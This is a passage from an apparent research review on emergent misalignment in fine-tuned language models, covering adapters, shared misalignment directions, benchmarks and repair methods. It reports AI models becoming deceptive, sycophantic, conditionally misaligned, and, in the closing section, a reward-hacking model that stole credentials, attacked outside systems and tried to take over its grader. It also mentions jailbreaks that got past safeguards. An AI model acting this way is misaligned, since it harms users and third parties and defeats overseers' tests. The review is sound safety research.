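If W writes to the residual stream, the adapter can only add one fixed vector b, scaled by how well the input matches a. Fine-tuning is therefore limited to a learned version of the addition test. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers.

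Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made models broadly misaligned with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports misalignment from a single adapter. Broad misalignment therefore doesn't require changes throughout the network, but this doesn't show that ordinary training makes only one change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that, in a model with several rank-1 adapters, Soligo and colleagues found signs that different adapters specialised in different kinds of misalignment.

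The vector that the adapter adds can also differ greatly from the direction found in the activations. Nadaf reports that the cosine between the two was only 0.04 in Soligo and colleagues' experiment. Removing the activation direction from the adapter's update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Later layers made the effects of the two vectors more similar, with a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. The same conversion probably made Nadaf's weight edits fail.

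Turner and colleagues also reported that the adapter rotated abruptly to a new direction partway through training, and linked this to the onset of misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* looked for a similar signal without clear success. However, Nadaf points out that the paper measured the similarity of successive adapters on one dataset and only in attention layers, without repeated runs or a statistical test. The two studies did not measure the same thing, so it is unclear how general the rotation is.

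### Why training finds the general solution

A rank-1 adapter could in principle learn to give bad advice about only one subject. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that such a narrow solution exists, but that the general one is more efficient and more stable. It fits the training data better for a change of a given size, and small disturbances to the weights worsen that fit less. Ordinary training would then favour the general solution even though the data covers only one subject.

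Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues give indirect support for the idea that the general solution is easier to reach and keep. They varied the learning schedule to steer training toward other solutions, but found no strong run that was better aligned on general questions and fitted the narrow data equally well, though one may exist. The models in *BLOCK-EM* are a partial counterexample, since they learned the bad advice with little broad misalignment and only a modest increase in training loss. But this required a constant penalty, and misalignment eventually returned anyway, as one would expect if the general solution is easier to reach and keep.

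This tendency toward the general solution is compatible with the speaker explanation. A pretrained model may already have a compact representation of a reckless writer, and strengthening it would be a simple way to make bad answers likely on every subject. A narrow solution would also have to represent which subjects the bad advice is limited to. But the same reasoning applies to any broad feature that makes the training answers more likely, so it doesn't show that the feature represents a person.

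### A sudden onset and a graded response

The addition tests somewhat support the idea that a single internal variable controls misalignment, since adding one direction per layer is enough to misalign a model. But they are evidence against the idea that misalignment is either on or off.

In Nadaf's experiment, the share of misaligned answers grew with the dose, but this alone could mean that a switch turned on in more and more of the answers. The mean alignment scores make that unlikely. At a dose of 0.20, 5.6% of the answers were misaligned. If each of these had scored zero and the rest had stayed at 94, the mean would have been about 89, but it was 79.9. Many answers must have become worse without falling below the threshold for misalignment. (Nadaf's counting rule leaves out some misaligned answers, but too few to account for this gap.)

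A gradual internal change can also produce a sudden change in behavior. Between doses of 0.15 and 0.30, the misalignment rate rose from 0.3% to 45.4%. If training moved the activations steadily along the persona direction, the model would seem normal for a while and then quickly become misaligned. Consistent with this, OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active before the misalignment score rose above zero. If the adapter instead rotated abruptly, the internal change itself would be sudden. Even then, the adapter's effect could keep growing after the rotation, so a sudden start doesn't imply that the variable has only two settings.

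Unlike fine-tuning, the addition test applies the direction at the same strength to every question. Nadaf's fine-tuned model never gave misaligned answers to some questions but gave them to others almost half the time. The direction may be equally strong for every question but affect some answers more, or the model may have learned to use it more in some contexts.

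## Comparing models misaligned by different data

If misalignment is a single switch, training on different subjects should shift the same variable. Testing this requires comparing several models, because removing a direction could repair each misaligned model even if each harmful dataset had produced a different direction.

### Similar directions after bad advice

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each of several models they had fine-tuned on different datasets. The cosine similarity between these directions was mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions, the magnitude is typically about 0.01. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in one model by removing a direction found in another. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between models trained separately from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct,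 compared with a measured baseline of 0.11.

Arturi and colleagues reported in 2025 that misaligned models also share parameter subspaces, meaning that the weight changes from different harmful datasets are largely combinations of the same few patterns. This is separate evidence of overlap, since similar activation directions don't imply similar weight changes.

Much of this work used three datasets from Turner and colleagues, which cover medicine, finance and extreme sports. In all three, a user asks for advice and the assistant recommends something reckless, such as putting a child's education fund into cryptocurrency or skipping most of the training before a first skydive. The similar directions could therefore represent misalignment in general or only something these datasets have in common.

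### A different direction after insecure code

Li, Dai and colleagues compared more varied datasets in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model of the same size, and computed the direction at every layer. One dataset expressed only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and contained no harmful advice. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing their content.

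| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
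| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

The near-zero cosine explains why removing the insecure-code direction didn't repair the medical model, but not why misalignment more than tripled. If the medical model's activations normally pointed away from that direction, removing their component along it would have moved them toward it, which may have caused the increase. The direction would then promote misalignment in the medical model too, which would support a shared mechanism. Adding the direction to the medical model would test this. Li and colleagues report the transfer for only one pair of models, and they didn't remove a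 random direction for comparison.

Two models can share a component of misalignment even when the cosine between their misalignment directions is low. Suppose the difference between misaligned and aligned answers has three components, for malice, subject and code style, and equals (3, 1, 0) in the medical model, (3, −1, 0) in the financial model and (1, 0, 5) in the insecure-code model. The cosine is then 0.80 between the two advice models and 0.19 between the medical and insecure-code models, although the malice component is positive in all three. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model would reduce its malice component only from 3 to 2.88, because that direction mostly represents code style.

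This concern is realistic because models trained on insecure code often write code-like answers to ordinary questions. In GPT-4o, OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active after training on either insecure code or bad advice, so a shared component is plausible. Li and colleagues could look for one by computing the insecure-code direction only from misaligned answers written in ordinary prose.

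### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment depends on how close a question is to the training data. They measured closeness in the original model, before any harmful training:

distance = 1 − cos(activation for the test question, average activation for the training questions)

The test set contained 822 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The researchers kept only prompts that a small model could answer harmfully when told to be evil. GPT-5.4 scored the "evilness" of each answer from the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100. The researchers then sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the evilness in each group.

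In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to the more distant groups of prompts were less evil. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The relationship would be weaker for individual prompts, because averaging over a group removes much of the noise. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60). For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. Li and colleagues found no such tendency for insecure code, so open-endedness doesn't explain the result there.

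They also compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models given a system prompt telling them to be evil. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change to an evil persona. But the prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, to +0.69 in Gemma. Fine-tuning could also activate a shared persona more strongly for prompts that resemble the training data. The distance result is therefore evidence against a persona that is equally active across all prompts, but not against a shared persona.

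The format of the data also matters. On the questions from Betley and colleagues, code versions of the advice data caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than advice versions with the same content. In one code version, a question about donating blood became a function to complete, with a field for whether the person takes dietary supplements. Some misalignment may have gone undetected because the test questions look like ordinary chat. Coding requests, which resemble the training data, might reveal more, as with GPT-4.1 after the teaching data.

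### Attention heads in common

Haseeb and Tahir checked whether the same attention heads produce the similar directions in the advice models. They traced each direction back to individual heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on the medical advice, one on the financial advice and one on the sports advice.

They ran the original model on a question, replacing one head's output with the same head's output from a misaligned model. They then measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 toward the misaligned model's direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in earlier layers and selected the five with the largest effect for each misaligned model. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number in common would be about 0.001, or about 0.01 even if only the 96 heads in the last six of those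 layers could rank so high.

To test whether the heads affect behavior, Haseeb and Tahir had each misaligned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
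| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent as before, so damage to the model doesn't explain the drop in misalignment. The rates are imprecise because they come from only nine questions with 16 answers each. Still, in each model, the top five reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets tried.

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three common heads from one misaligned model to another. They measured the effect on the model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over a fixed aligned one, and calculated

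recovery = (preference with donor's heads − preference with original heads) / (normal preference − preference with original heads)

A recovery of 1 means that the donor's heads work as well as the model's own. For example, the financial model's average preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's, 0.004 with the sports model's and −0.037 with the medical model's. Average recovery in the six pairings ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the misaligned models' heads are largely interchangeable, at least for fixed answers.

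A head's output depends on its input, so these heads may only be passing on a change from an earlier layer, and the result doesn't show that training acted mainly on them. Putting a misaligned model's top five heads into the original model also produced only 22% to 52% of the full shift toward the misalignment direction. All three models had the same base, the same kind of training data and the same random seed. The experiment strengthens the case that advice datasets have a common mechanism, but it can't resolve the conflict over insecure code.

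### Weights for harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for a common mechanism in individual weights. They first gave harmful requests to models without harmful fine-tuning. They got past the models' safeguards with jailbreaks, such as starting a harmful answer for the model to continue.

They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. This product estimates how the loss would change if the weight were zero. They then zeroed the weights that most supported harmful answers, except those also important for ordinary tasks. Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, greatly reduced harmful answers.

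Weights identified using one kind of harm also mattered for others. For example, removing those identified using malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, so their knowledge of harm was mostly intact.

This separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities was clearer in models with safety training. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, the researchers could impair harmful answers without relying on refusals only after the model had been through DPO. The title of an earlier version of the paper describes the mechanism as "unified". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite that version as attributing emergent misalignment to the release of harmful capabilities that safety training had compressed.

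However, when Orgad and colleagues removed these weights before narrow fine-tuning, emergent misalignment did not fall. To reduce it, they had to identify a different set of weights, using the answers of models already fine-tuned on bad advice. When they removed that set from the original model, later training caused less emergent misalignment, and the model still learned the narrow behavior. Removing weights identified with one advice dataset also reduced the misalignment caused by another in most cases, while removing random weights did not.

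A model's ability to help with a harmful request and its tendency to volunteer harmful advice after narrow training seem to depend on different critical weights. Each may have a mechanism that works across subjects. Orgad and colleagues caution that they have shown only that the weights are necessary, because the model collapses when all the other weights are removed. Their emergent misalignment experiments used the three advice datasets, so they don't show whether misalignment from training on insecure code depends on the same weights.

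Nadaf's weight edits may have failed because Nadaf derived them from activation directions, while Orgad and colleagues chose weights by their estimated effect on the answers. The interventions also came at different stages.

### Tasks, subjects and the base model

The data used to misalign a model can differ in subject or in task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They wrote a harmful dataset for each of the 12 combinations and tested every resulting model on all 12.

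Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring is more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone about finance than when summarising a medical text. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the assistant tell a user what to do. The early advice datasets varied the subject but not the task, so they covered the kind of change that misalignment spreads across most easily.

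Some questions also give a model little opportunity to answer in a way that is harmful but coherent. Askin and colleagues had a judge model rate this opportunity from the question alone, and misalignment was more frequent on questions with higher ratings. A low rate of misalignment on summaries may therefore partly reflect a lack of opportunity.

To control the task and the subject exactly, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, and they labelled one "misaligned" although it was harmless. As in the earlier comparison, changing the task reduced the spread of misalignment more than changing the subject did. Misalignment also spread further between subjects on tasks the model had learned well, possibly because the model used the same computations for those tasks in every subject. This result comes from only six tasks.

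Pretraining affected how far the same fine-tuning data spread misalignment to other subjects, mainly on a task the model had learned poorly. When the share of "misaligned" answers in the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%, the misalignment that spread rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest.

Misaligned models can also pass on patterns specific to their own training. Askin and colleagues trained a student model to match a teacher model's token probabilities. They varied the teacher and the texts separately, and tested the student on four combinations of subject and task. When the teacher had been misaligned by medical tutoring, the student's average misalignment was about 52%, whether the texts came from that teacher or from a model misaligned by sports summaries. When the sports-summary model was the teacher, the average was 13% to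 16%. The pattern across subjects and tasks also followed the teacher. The tutoring model's student misbehaved more on medical tutoring than on sports summaries, while the summary model's student did the opposite. If the two teachers differed only in how far training had moved one shared switch, one would expect the same pattern at two strengths. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, likewise found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can behave very differently.

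Repairing the models with good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whatever had caused it. This could mean that the models share a variable that is easy to reset, or that their earlier safety training is easy to restore.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that test questions that overlapped more with the training questions inside the model before fine-tuning generally moved in more similar directions afterwards. In the middle of a 64-layer network, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how closely the shifts matched, compared with about 3% for random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. This fits the distance result of Li and colleagues. But one direction wasn't enough to describe the shifts. Using more directions from the training questions kept improving the reconstruction, up to the maximum of 128.

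The base model also had some influence. The misaligned model tended to score worse on questions where the base model scored worse, but the average correlation was only about 0.3. Differences in misalignment between datasets can also reflect how thoroughly a model learned each one, because misalignment usually increased as training loss fell.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. If ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training, misaligned models could share a direction partly for that reason. A comparison of harmful datasets therefore needs a control model trained on good answers in the same format.

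Nadaf's results suggest that bad examples from different subjects reinforce each other. With the total amount of bad data held constant, spreading it over four subjects produced more misalignment than using one. The increase was larger than one would expect from merging the weight changes of separate models or from more varied data alone. This result favors a shared disposition over unrelated side effects, which should weaken as each subject gets fewer examples.

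### Dataset, model family or method

Differences between model families can't be the main reason findings about shared directions conflict. Within Olmo alone, the medical direction closely matched the financial one but not the insecure-code one. There was a similar split in Qwen between chat and code formats.

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on insecure code to test whether different model families share a direction. Because the models' activations have different dimensions, Syed fitted a linear map to translate each model's direction for the others. Syed then measured how many of 115 non-coding questions a model answered with code or references to insecure code, which is not the same as measuring misalignment.

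Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this number by 21 to 51, and random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models. Translated directions reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 pairings, but random or perpendicular directions of the same length reduced it by about as much. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence of a direction shared between families.

Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used the same calculation as Soligo and colleagues, a difference of averages, and also found high cosines between advice datasets, so the calculation doesn't create the disagreement. But a difference of averages can't separate malice from code style. Li and colleagues also used full fine-tuning throughout, whereas much of the earlier work used LoRA, and Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that this choice matters for insecure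 code. Repeating the Olmo comparison with LoRA would show whether the training method contributes to the low cosines.

The best-supported explanation is that the early datasets were similar. Rewriting medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46, while replacing it with unpopular tastes in a chat format left it at 0.80. Format therefore changed the direction more than content did. Similarly, in Askin and colleagues' experiments, task limited the spread of misalignment more than subject did. A cosine of 0.46 is still far above chance, so the two versions of the medical data have much in common.

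Li and colleagues compared the code-format datasets only with advice datasets, not with each other. If two code datasets with different content gave nearly the same direction, misalignment might have a few shared directions, one for each broad kind of task. If they gave different directions, the agreement between advice datasets would look more like a special case.

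## Which behaviours change, and in which situations

If misalignment depends on one internal variable, then deception, abuse, flattery and other bad behaviours should become more common together. An overall misalignment rate can't show whether they do, because a model that often lies and a model that often insults people can have the same rate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had already noted such a difference between models trained on insecure code, which tended to seek control and violate privacy, and models trained on bad advice, which tended to recommend harmful things.

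### Eight behaviours in place of one rate

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure such differences under the same conditions for every model. Its 3,202 test items come from established benchmarks and cover eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment (such as a stated wish to escape human oversight), help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

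The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 models. Two judge models scored ten answers to each question. The researchers left out questions on the subject of the training data, such as requests for malware when a model had trained on insecure code. They also fine-tuned 104 control models on good answers, using the same prompts as the harmful data for 12 of the 13 datasets.

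For each behaviour, they compared how often a model showed it before and after fine-tuning:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every answer now shows the behaviour. A rise from 60% to 80% of answers and a rise from 0% to 50% are both shifts of 0.5, because each covers half the remaining distance to 100%.

The shift measure makes increases from a high starting rate look large. Before any fine-tuning, the models already answered 40% to 70% of the deception questions deceptively. Deception in Gemma-4-31B then rose by 12 percentage points, a shift of 0.43. Dangerous content in Llama-3.3-70B rose by 26 points, but its shift was only 0.28.

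The average shift was 0.23 after harmful training and −0.02 after control training, so the bad answers, rather than the subject or format of the data, caused most of the change. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.28 after training on secure code. The secure-code data shares few prompts with the insecure-code data, so part of this model's response to insecure code may come from training on code in general.

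### Similar averages, different profiles

The table shows the shifts of three models with similar averages. (The averages differ slightly from the mean of the rows because the researchers excluded some behaviours for some datasets.)

| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.236 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| Deception | 0.408 | 0.587 | 0.583 |
| Hallucination | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.271 |
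| Discrimination | 0.245 | 0.207 | 0.224 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.254 |
| Sycophancy | 0.223 | 0.116 | 0.005 |
| Abusive content | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.162 |
| Dangerous content | 0.172 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.024 |

Deception rose by 35 points in both Gemma models and by 18 in Qwen3-8B, and the formula doesn't cause this difference. Dangerous content increased less in the Gemma models than in Qwen3-8B. The two Gemma models are statistically tied on the average, but only the larger one became noticeably more sycophantic. That difference is less certain than it looks, because the published estimate of the larger model's sycophancy, 0.116, falls outside its published 95% interval of 0.125 to 0.194.

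A single named behaviour can include several that change by different amounts. Across all models and datasets, sycophancy rose by 0.25 on political questions but hardly at all when a user just asked whether the model was sure of its answer.

Domingues and colleagues also tested all 104 models on the eight Betley questions. They compared pairs of models that had the same misalignment rate on those questions, and looked at the behaviour on which each pair differed most. The median of these largest differences was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they measured a single model twice on different samples of test items. But the models' average shifts across all behaviours differed by a median of only 0.04 within pairs. The misalignment rate on the Betley questions therefore measures fairly well how much a model has changed, but not which behaviours changed.

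In many of these pairs, both models probably scored zero or close to it. Of the 5,356 possible pairs, 1,317 had the same rate, about as many as 50 or so models scoring zero would produce. If so, the eight questions often simply miss changes that a longer test detects. For example, models trained on insecure code had a rate of 0% on the Betley questions, but discrimination had risen by 0.18. The five models with rates of 45% to 48% had very similar profiles. Strongly misaligned models may converge on the same behaviour, or their scores may only have little room left to differ.

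### One main component

An appendix to the same paper reports a result that seems to point the other way. Domingues and colleagues calculated how strongly the eight behaviours correlate across the 104 models, then split the variation into uncorrelated components, each a weighted mixture of the behaviours. The standard formula for the number of dimensions in such data is

effective dimension = 1 / Σ (share of variance)²

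with one term in the sum for each component. The result is 1 if all eight behaviours rise and fall together, and 8 if they vary independently. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, the second for 9.8% and the third for 4.1%. These three alone give 1 / (0.601 + 0.010 + 0.002) = 1.63, which matches the reported figure, because the other five add almost nothing. When the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels, the effective dimension was 7.38.

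All eight behaviours contribute to the first component in the same direction, so it roughly measures how misaligned a model is overall. The second mainly reflects deception, and the third mainly reflects help with weapons of mass destruction.

This is compatible with different profiles because behaviours can share a strong common component and still differ a good deal. If every pair of behaviours were equally correlated, a first component that explains 77.5% of the variance would imply a correlation of 0.74. One behaviour would then leave 45% of the variation in another unexplained.

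The two analyses also concern different kinds of variation. Before calculating the correlations, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile from the profiles of the models trained on it. The effective dimension therefore describes how models trained on the same dataset differ, not whether insecure code and bad medical advice produce the same profile. The comparison of same-rate pairs includes differences between datasets.

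The low dimension is also limited evidence for a single switch, because it could also arise if each behaviour had a separate cause but fine-tuning affected some models more strongly than others. All eight behaviours would then rise together in the strongly affected models, and one component would dominate. The extremes fit this explanation. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift of any model on all eight behaviours, and it also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability.

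At the other extreme, the average shift in Qwen3.8-27B was 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had a limited effect on its unusual architecture, in which only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. Training on hallucinations and on sycophantic answers didn't increase even those two behaviours on new subjects. The model may therefore not have learned what the data taught, in which case its score is weak evidence that it resists emergent misalignment.

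A better test would be to train one model on one dataset many times with different random seeds. If a single variable controls misalignment, the runs that produce more deception should also produce more abuse. Domingues and colleagues had only one run for each combination of model and dataset.

### Judges, thresholds and questions

The profiles depend on how the answers are scored. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and thresholds, and the misalignment rate changed substantially. Dickson found in 2025 that the rate also depends heavily on the format of the response. Domingues and colleagues cite both findings as reasons for their more elaborate procedure.

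EMERGE's ranking of models is fairly stable. No model moved by more than one place across 15 combinations of thresholds for coherence and misalignment, and both judges produced the same ranking.

However, two judges can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers also compared each judge with one person's labels for a sample of answers. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged about 0.6 for each judge, but it was only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception, and 0.30 for both judges for weapons of mass destruction. These estimates are imprecise because they use about 22 answers per behaviour. But deception and weapons of mass destruction dominate the second and third components, so some of the apparent differences between profiles may be scoring errors.

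Lost ability could also be mistaken for misalignment, since both can produce wrong answers. On the four behaviours that the judges scored against a correct answer, the average shift was 0.26 after harmful training and −0.02 after control training, but the average change in ability differed by only 1.5 points between the two. So lost ability probably explains little of the average shift, though it may explain more in Ministral-3-14B.

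Misalignment rates can depend on the questions asked, as they did for GPT-4o after training on insecure code. They also depend on the training data and the model. The models in EMERGE averaged 0% on the Betley questions after training on wrong mathematics, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got over 60% from Qwen3.6-27B after training it on their worst mathematics answers. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

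### A recovery that depended on answer length

Several studies found that a small amount of good data quickly repairs a misaligned model, as one would expect if training only had to reset one variable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues tested whether training could move a model back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples and stayed low during the second round of risky advice, as if the safe advice had protected the model.

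The researchers then noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the same questions, were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model. They report in the abstract that the rapid recovery also largely disappeared, but in a caption for the matched experiment they still describe the model realigning soon afterwards. The evidence that the length difference explains the apparent immunity is therefore clearer than the evidence that it explains the rapid recovery.

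Rao and colleagues don't explain why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones. The judge may also have rated longer answers as better aligned. Rao and colleagues mention similar trends with medical advice, but they used only one model. Other repair experiments also need to be checked for the effect of length, including the one in which OpenAI's researchers removed misalignment with 200 harmless examples.

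### Stopping before misalignment appears

A model can learn the narrow task before it becomes broadly misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, saving several versions of each during the 40 training steps. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would confront the person with a gun and make them beg for their life.

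Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did in one of their two. For each of these runs, the researchers looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than the secure-code control.

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Coding skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
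| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |

Stopping DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 therefore kept nearly all of the skill (here, writing insecure code) without measurable misalignment. But the safe stopping point varied from step 8 to step 36, so developers would have to test each model during training. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the original value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

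Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment, and they saw consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion parameters, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The delay shows that learning to write insecure code doesn't immediately make a model misbehave elsewhere. The insecure code and the later misbehaviour could still have the same cause, because a shared variable that grows steadily, like OpenAI's toxic persona feature, may not affect unrelated answers until later.

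A test that finds no significant difference may still miss misalignment that other prompts would reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore tried adversarial prompts on the models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse by about as much as its secure-code control, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained, misaligned version. Stopping early seems to have hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B instead of preventing it.

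### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for cases where a model looks aligned on general questions but misbehaves when the prompt resembles its training data. They are mainly concerned that common remedies can produce this result, so a developer who tests only general questions would think the problem was solved. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

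Another remedy, inoculation prompting, works similarly. Developers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with the request. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

Broad benchmarks can miss conditional misalignment. EMERGE excludes questions on the training subject to measure only how far misalignment spreads, so a model that misbehaves only when it sees wording like that of its training prompts could score close to zero. A developer would need to run the same questions twice, once in plain form and once with features of the training prompts, such as their format, stated purpose or system prompt. The relevant feature could be hard to guess, like the user name Michael in the bird-name experiment by Clarke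 and colleagues.

### A model that cheats when it sees a grader

*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026), describes a case in which the important feature was a grader, a program or model that scores the work. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward during reinforcement learning by cheating instead of completing the task as intended. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider this a plausible proxy for what an ordinary training run might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

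The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and then did much worse things in simulated tests. One simulation reproduced an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved through the computer cluster, tried to obtain the answer key from Hugging Face and tried to take control of the grader. In another simulation, the instructions prohibited attacks on anything outside the test, but the model attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. Before it was trained on exploitable environments, the model had never made an unauthorised attack.

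While misbehaving, Hacker-Opus often wrote in its reasoning that it needed to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no misaligned action that would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. They warn that the model would be very hard to identify as misaligned using ordinary alignment tests.

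When there is no grader, the model lacks the cue, whereas it may still recognise that it will be graded on a task where cheating brings no benefit. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a more direct comparison from the study. Hacker-Opus refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to help with the same kind of request by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. This suggests that the grader made the difference.

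It is unclear why the misconduct stayed so limited when training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in ordinary conversation. Astral Codex Ten speculates that the model may treat cheating as acceptable because it helps it pass its training, much as insecure code was acceptable when requested for teaching. The use of reinforcement learning doesn't explain the difference by itself, because OpenAI's researchers had made o3-mini broadly misaligned by rewarding incorrect answers. Domingues and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reward hacking in production training led to emergent misalignment.

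### One variable with several settings, or several habits

These results are compatible with a shared variable whose value depends on the prompt, but hard to reconcile with a switch that training turns on for every prompt. In Nadaf's addition test, almost none of the answers were misaligned at a dose of 0.15, and about a fifth were at 0.25. If fine-tuning left a model at the equivalent of 0.15 on general questions, and wording from the training data raised this to 0.25, the model would look aligned until someone used that wording, even though the same variable was involved in both cases.

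Training could also have produced separate habits, each with its own cue. The writer Nostalgebraist, whose argument Astral Codex Ten summarises, claims that reflexes, such as a clickbait style of writing, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, while long plans to reach a goal, such as a hacking attack, do not. If he is right, different kinds of bad behaviour spread by different rules, which fits the diffuse account better. But his evidence is mostly his own everyday use of two models.

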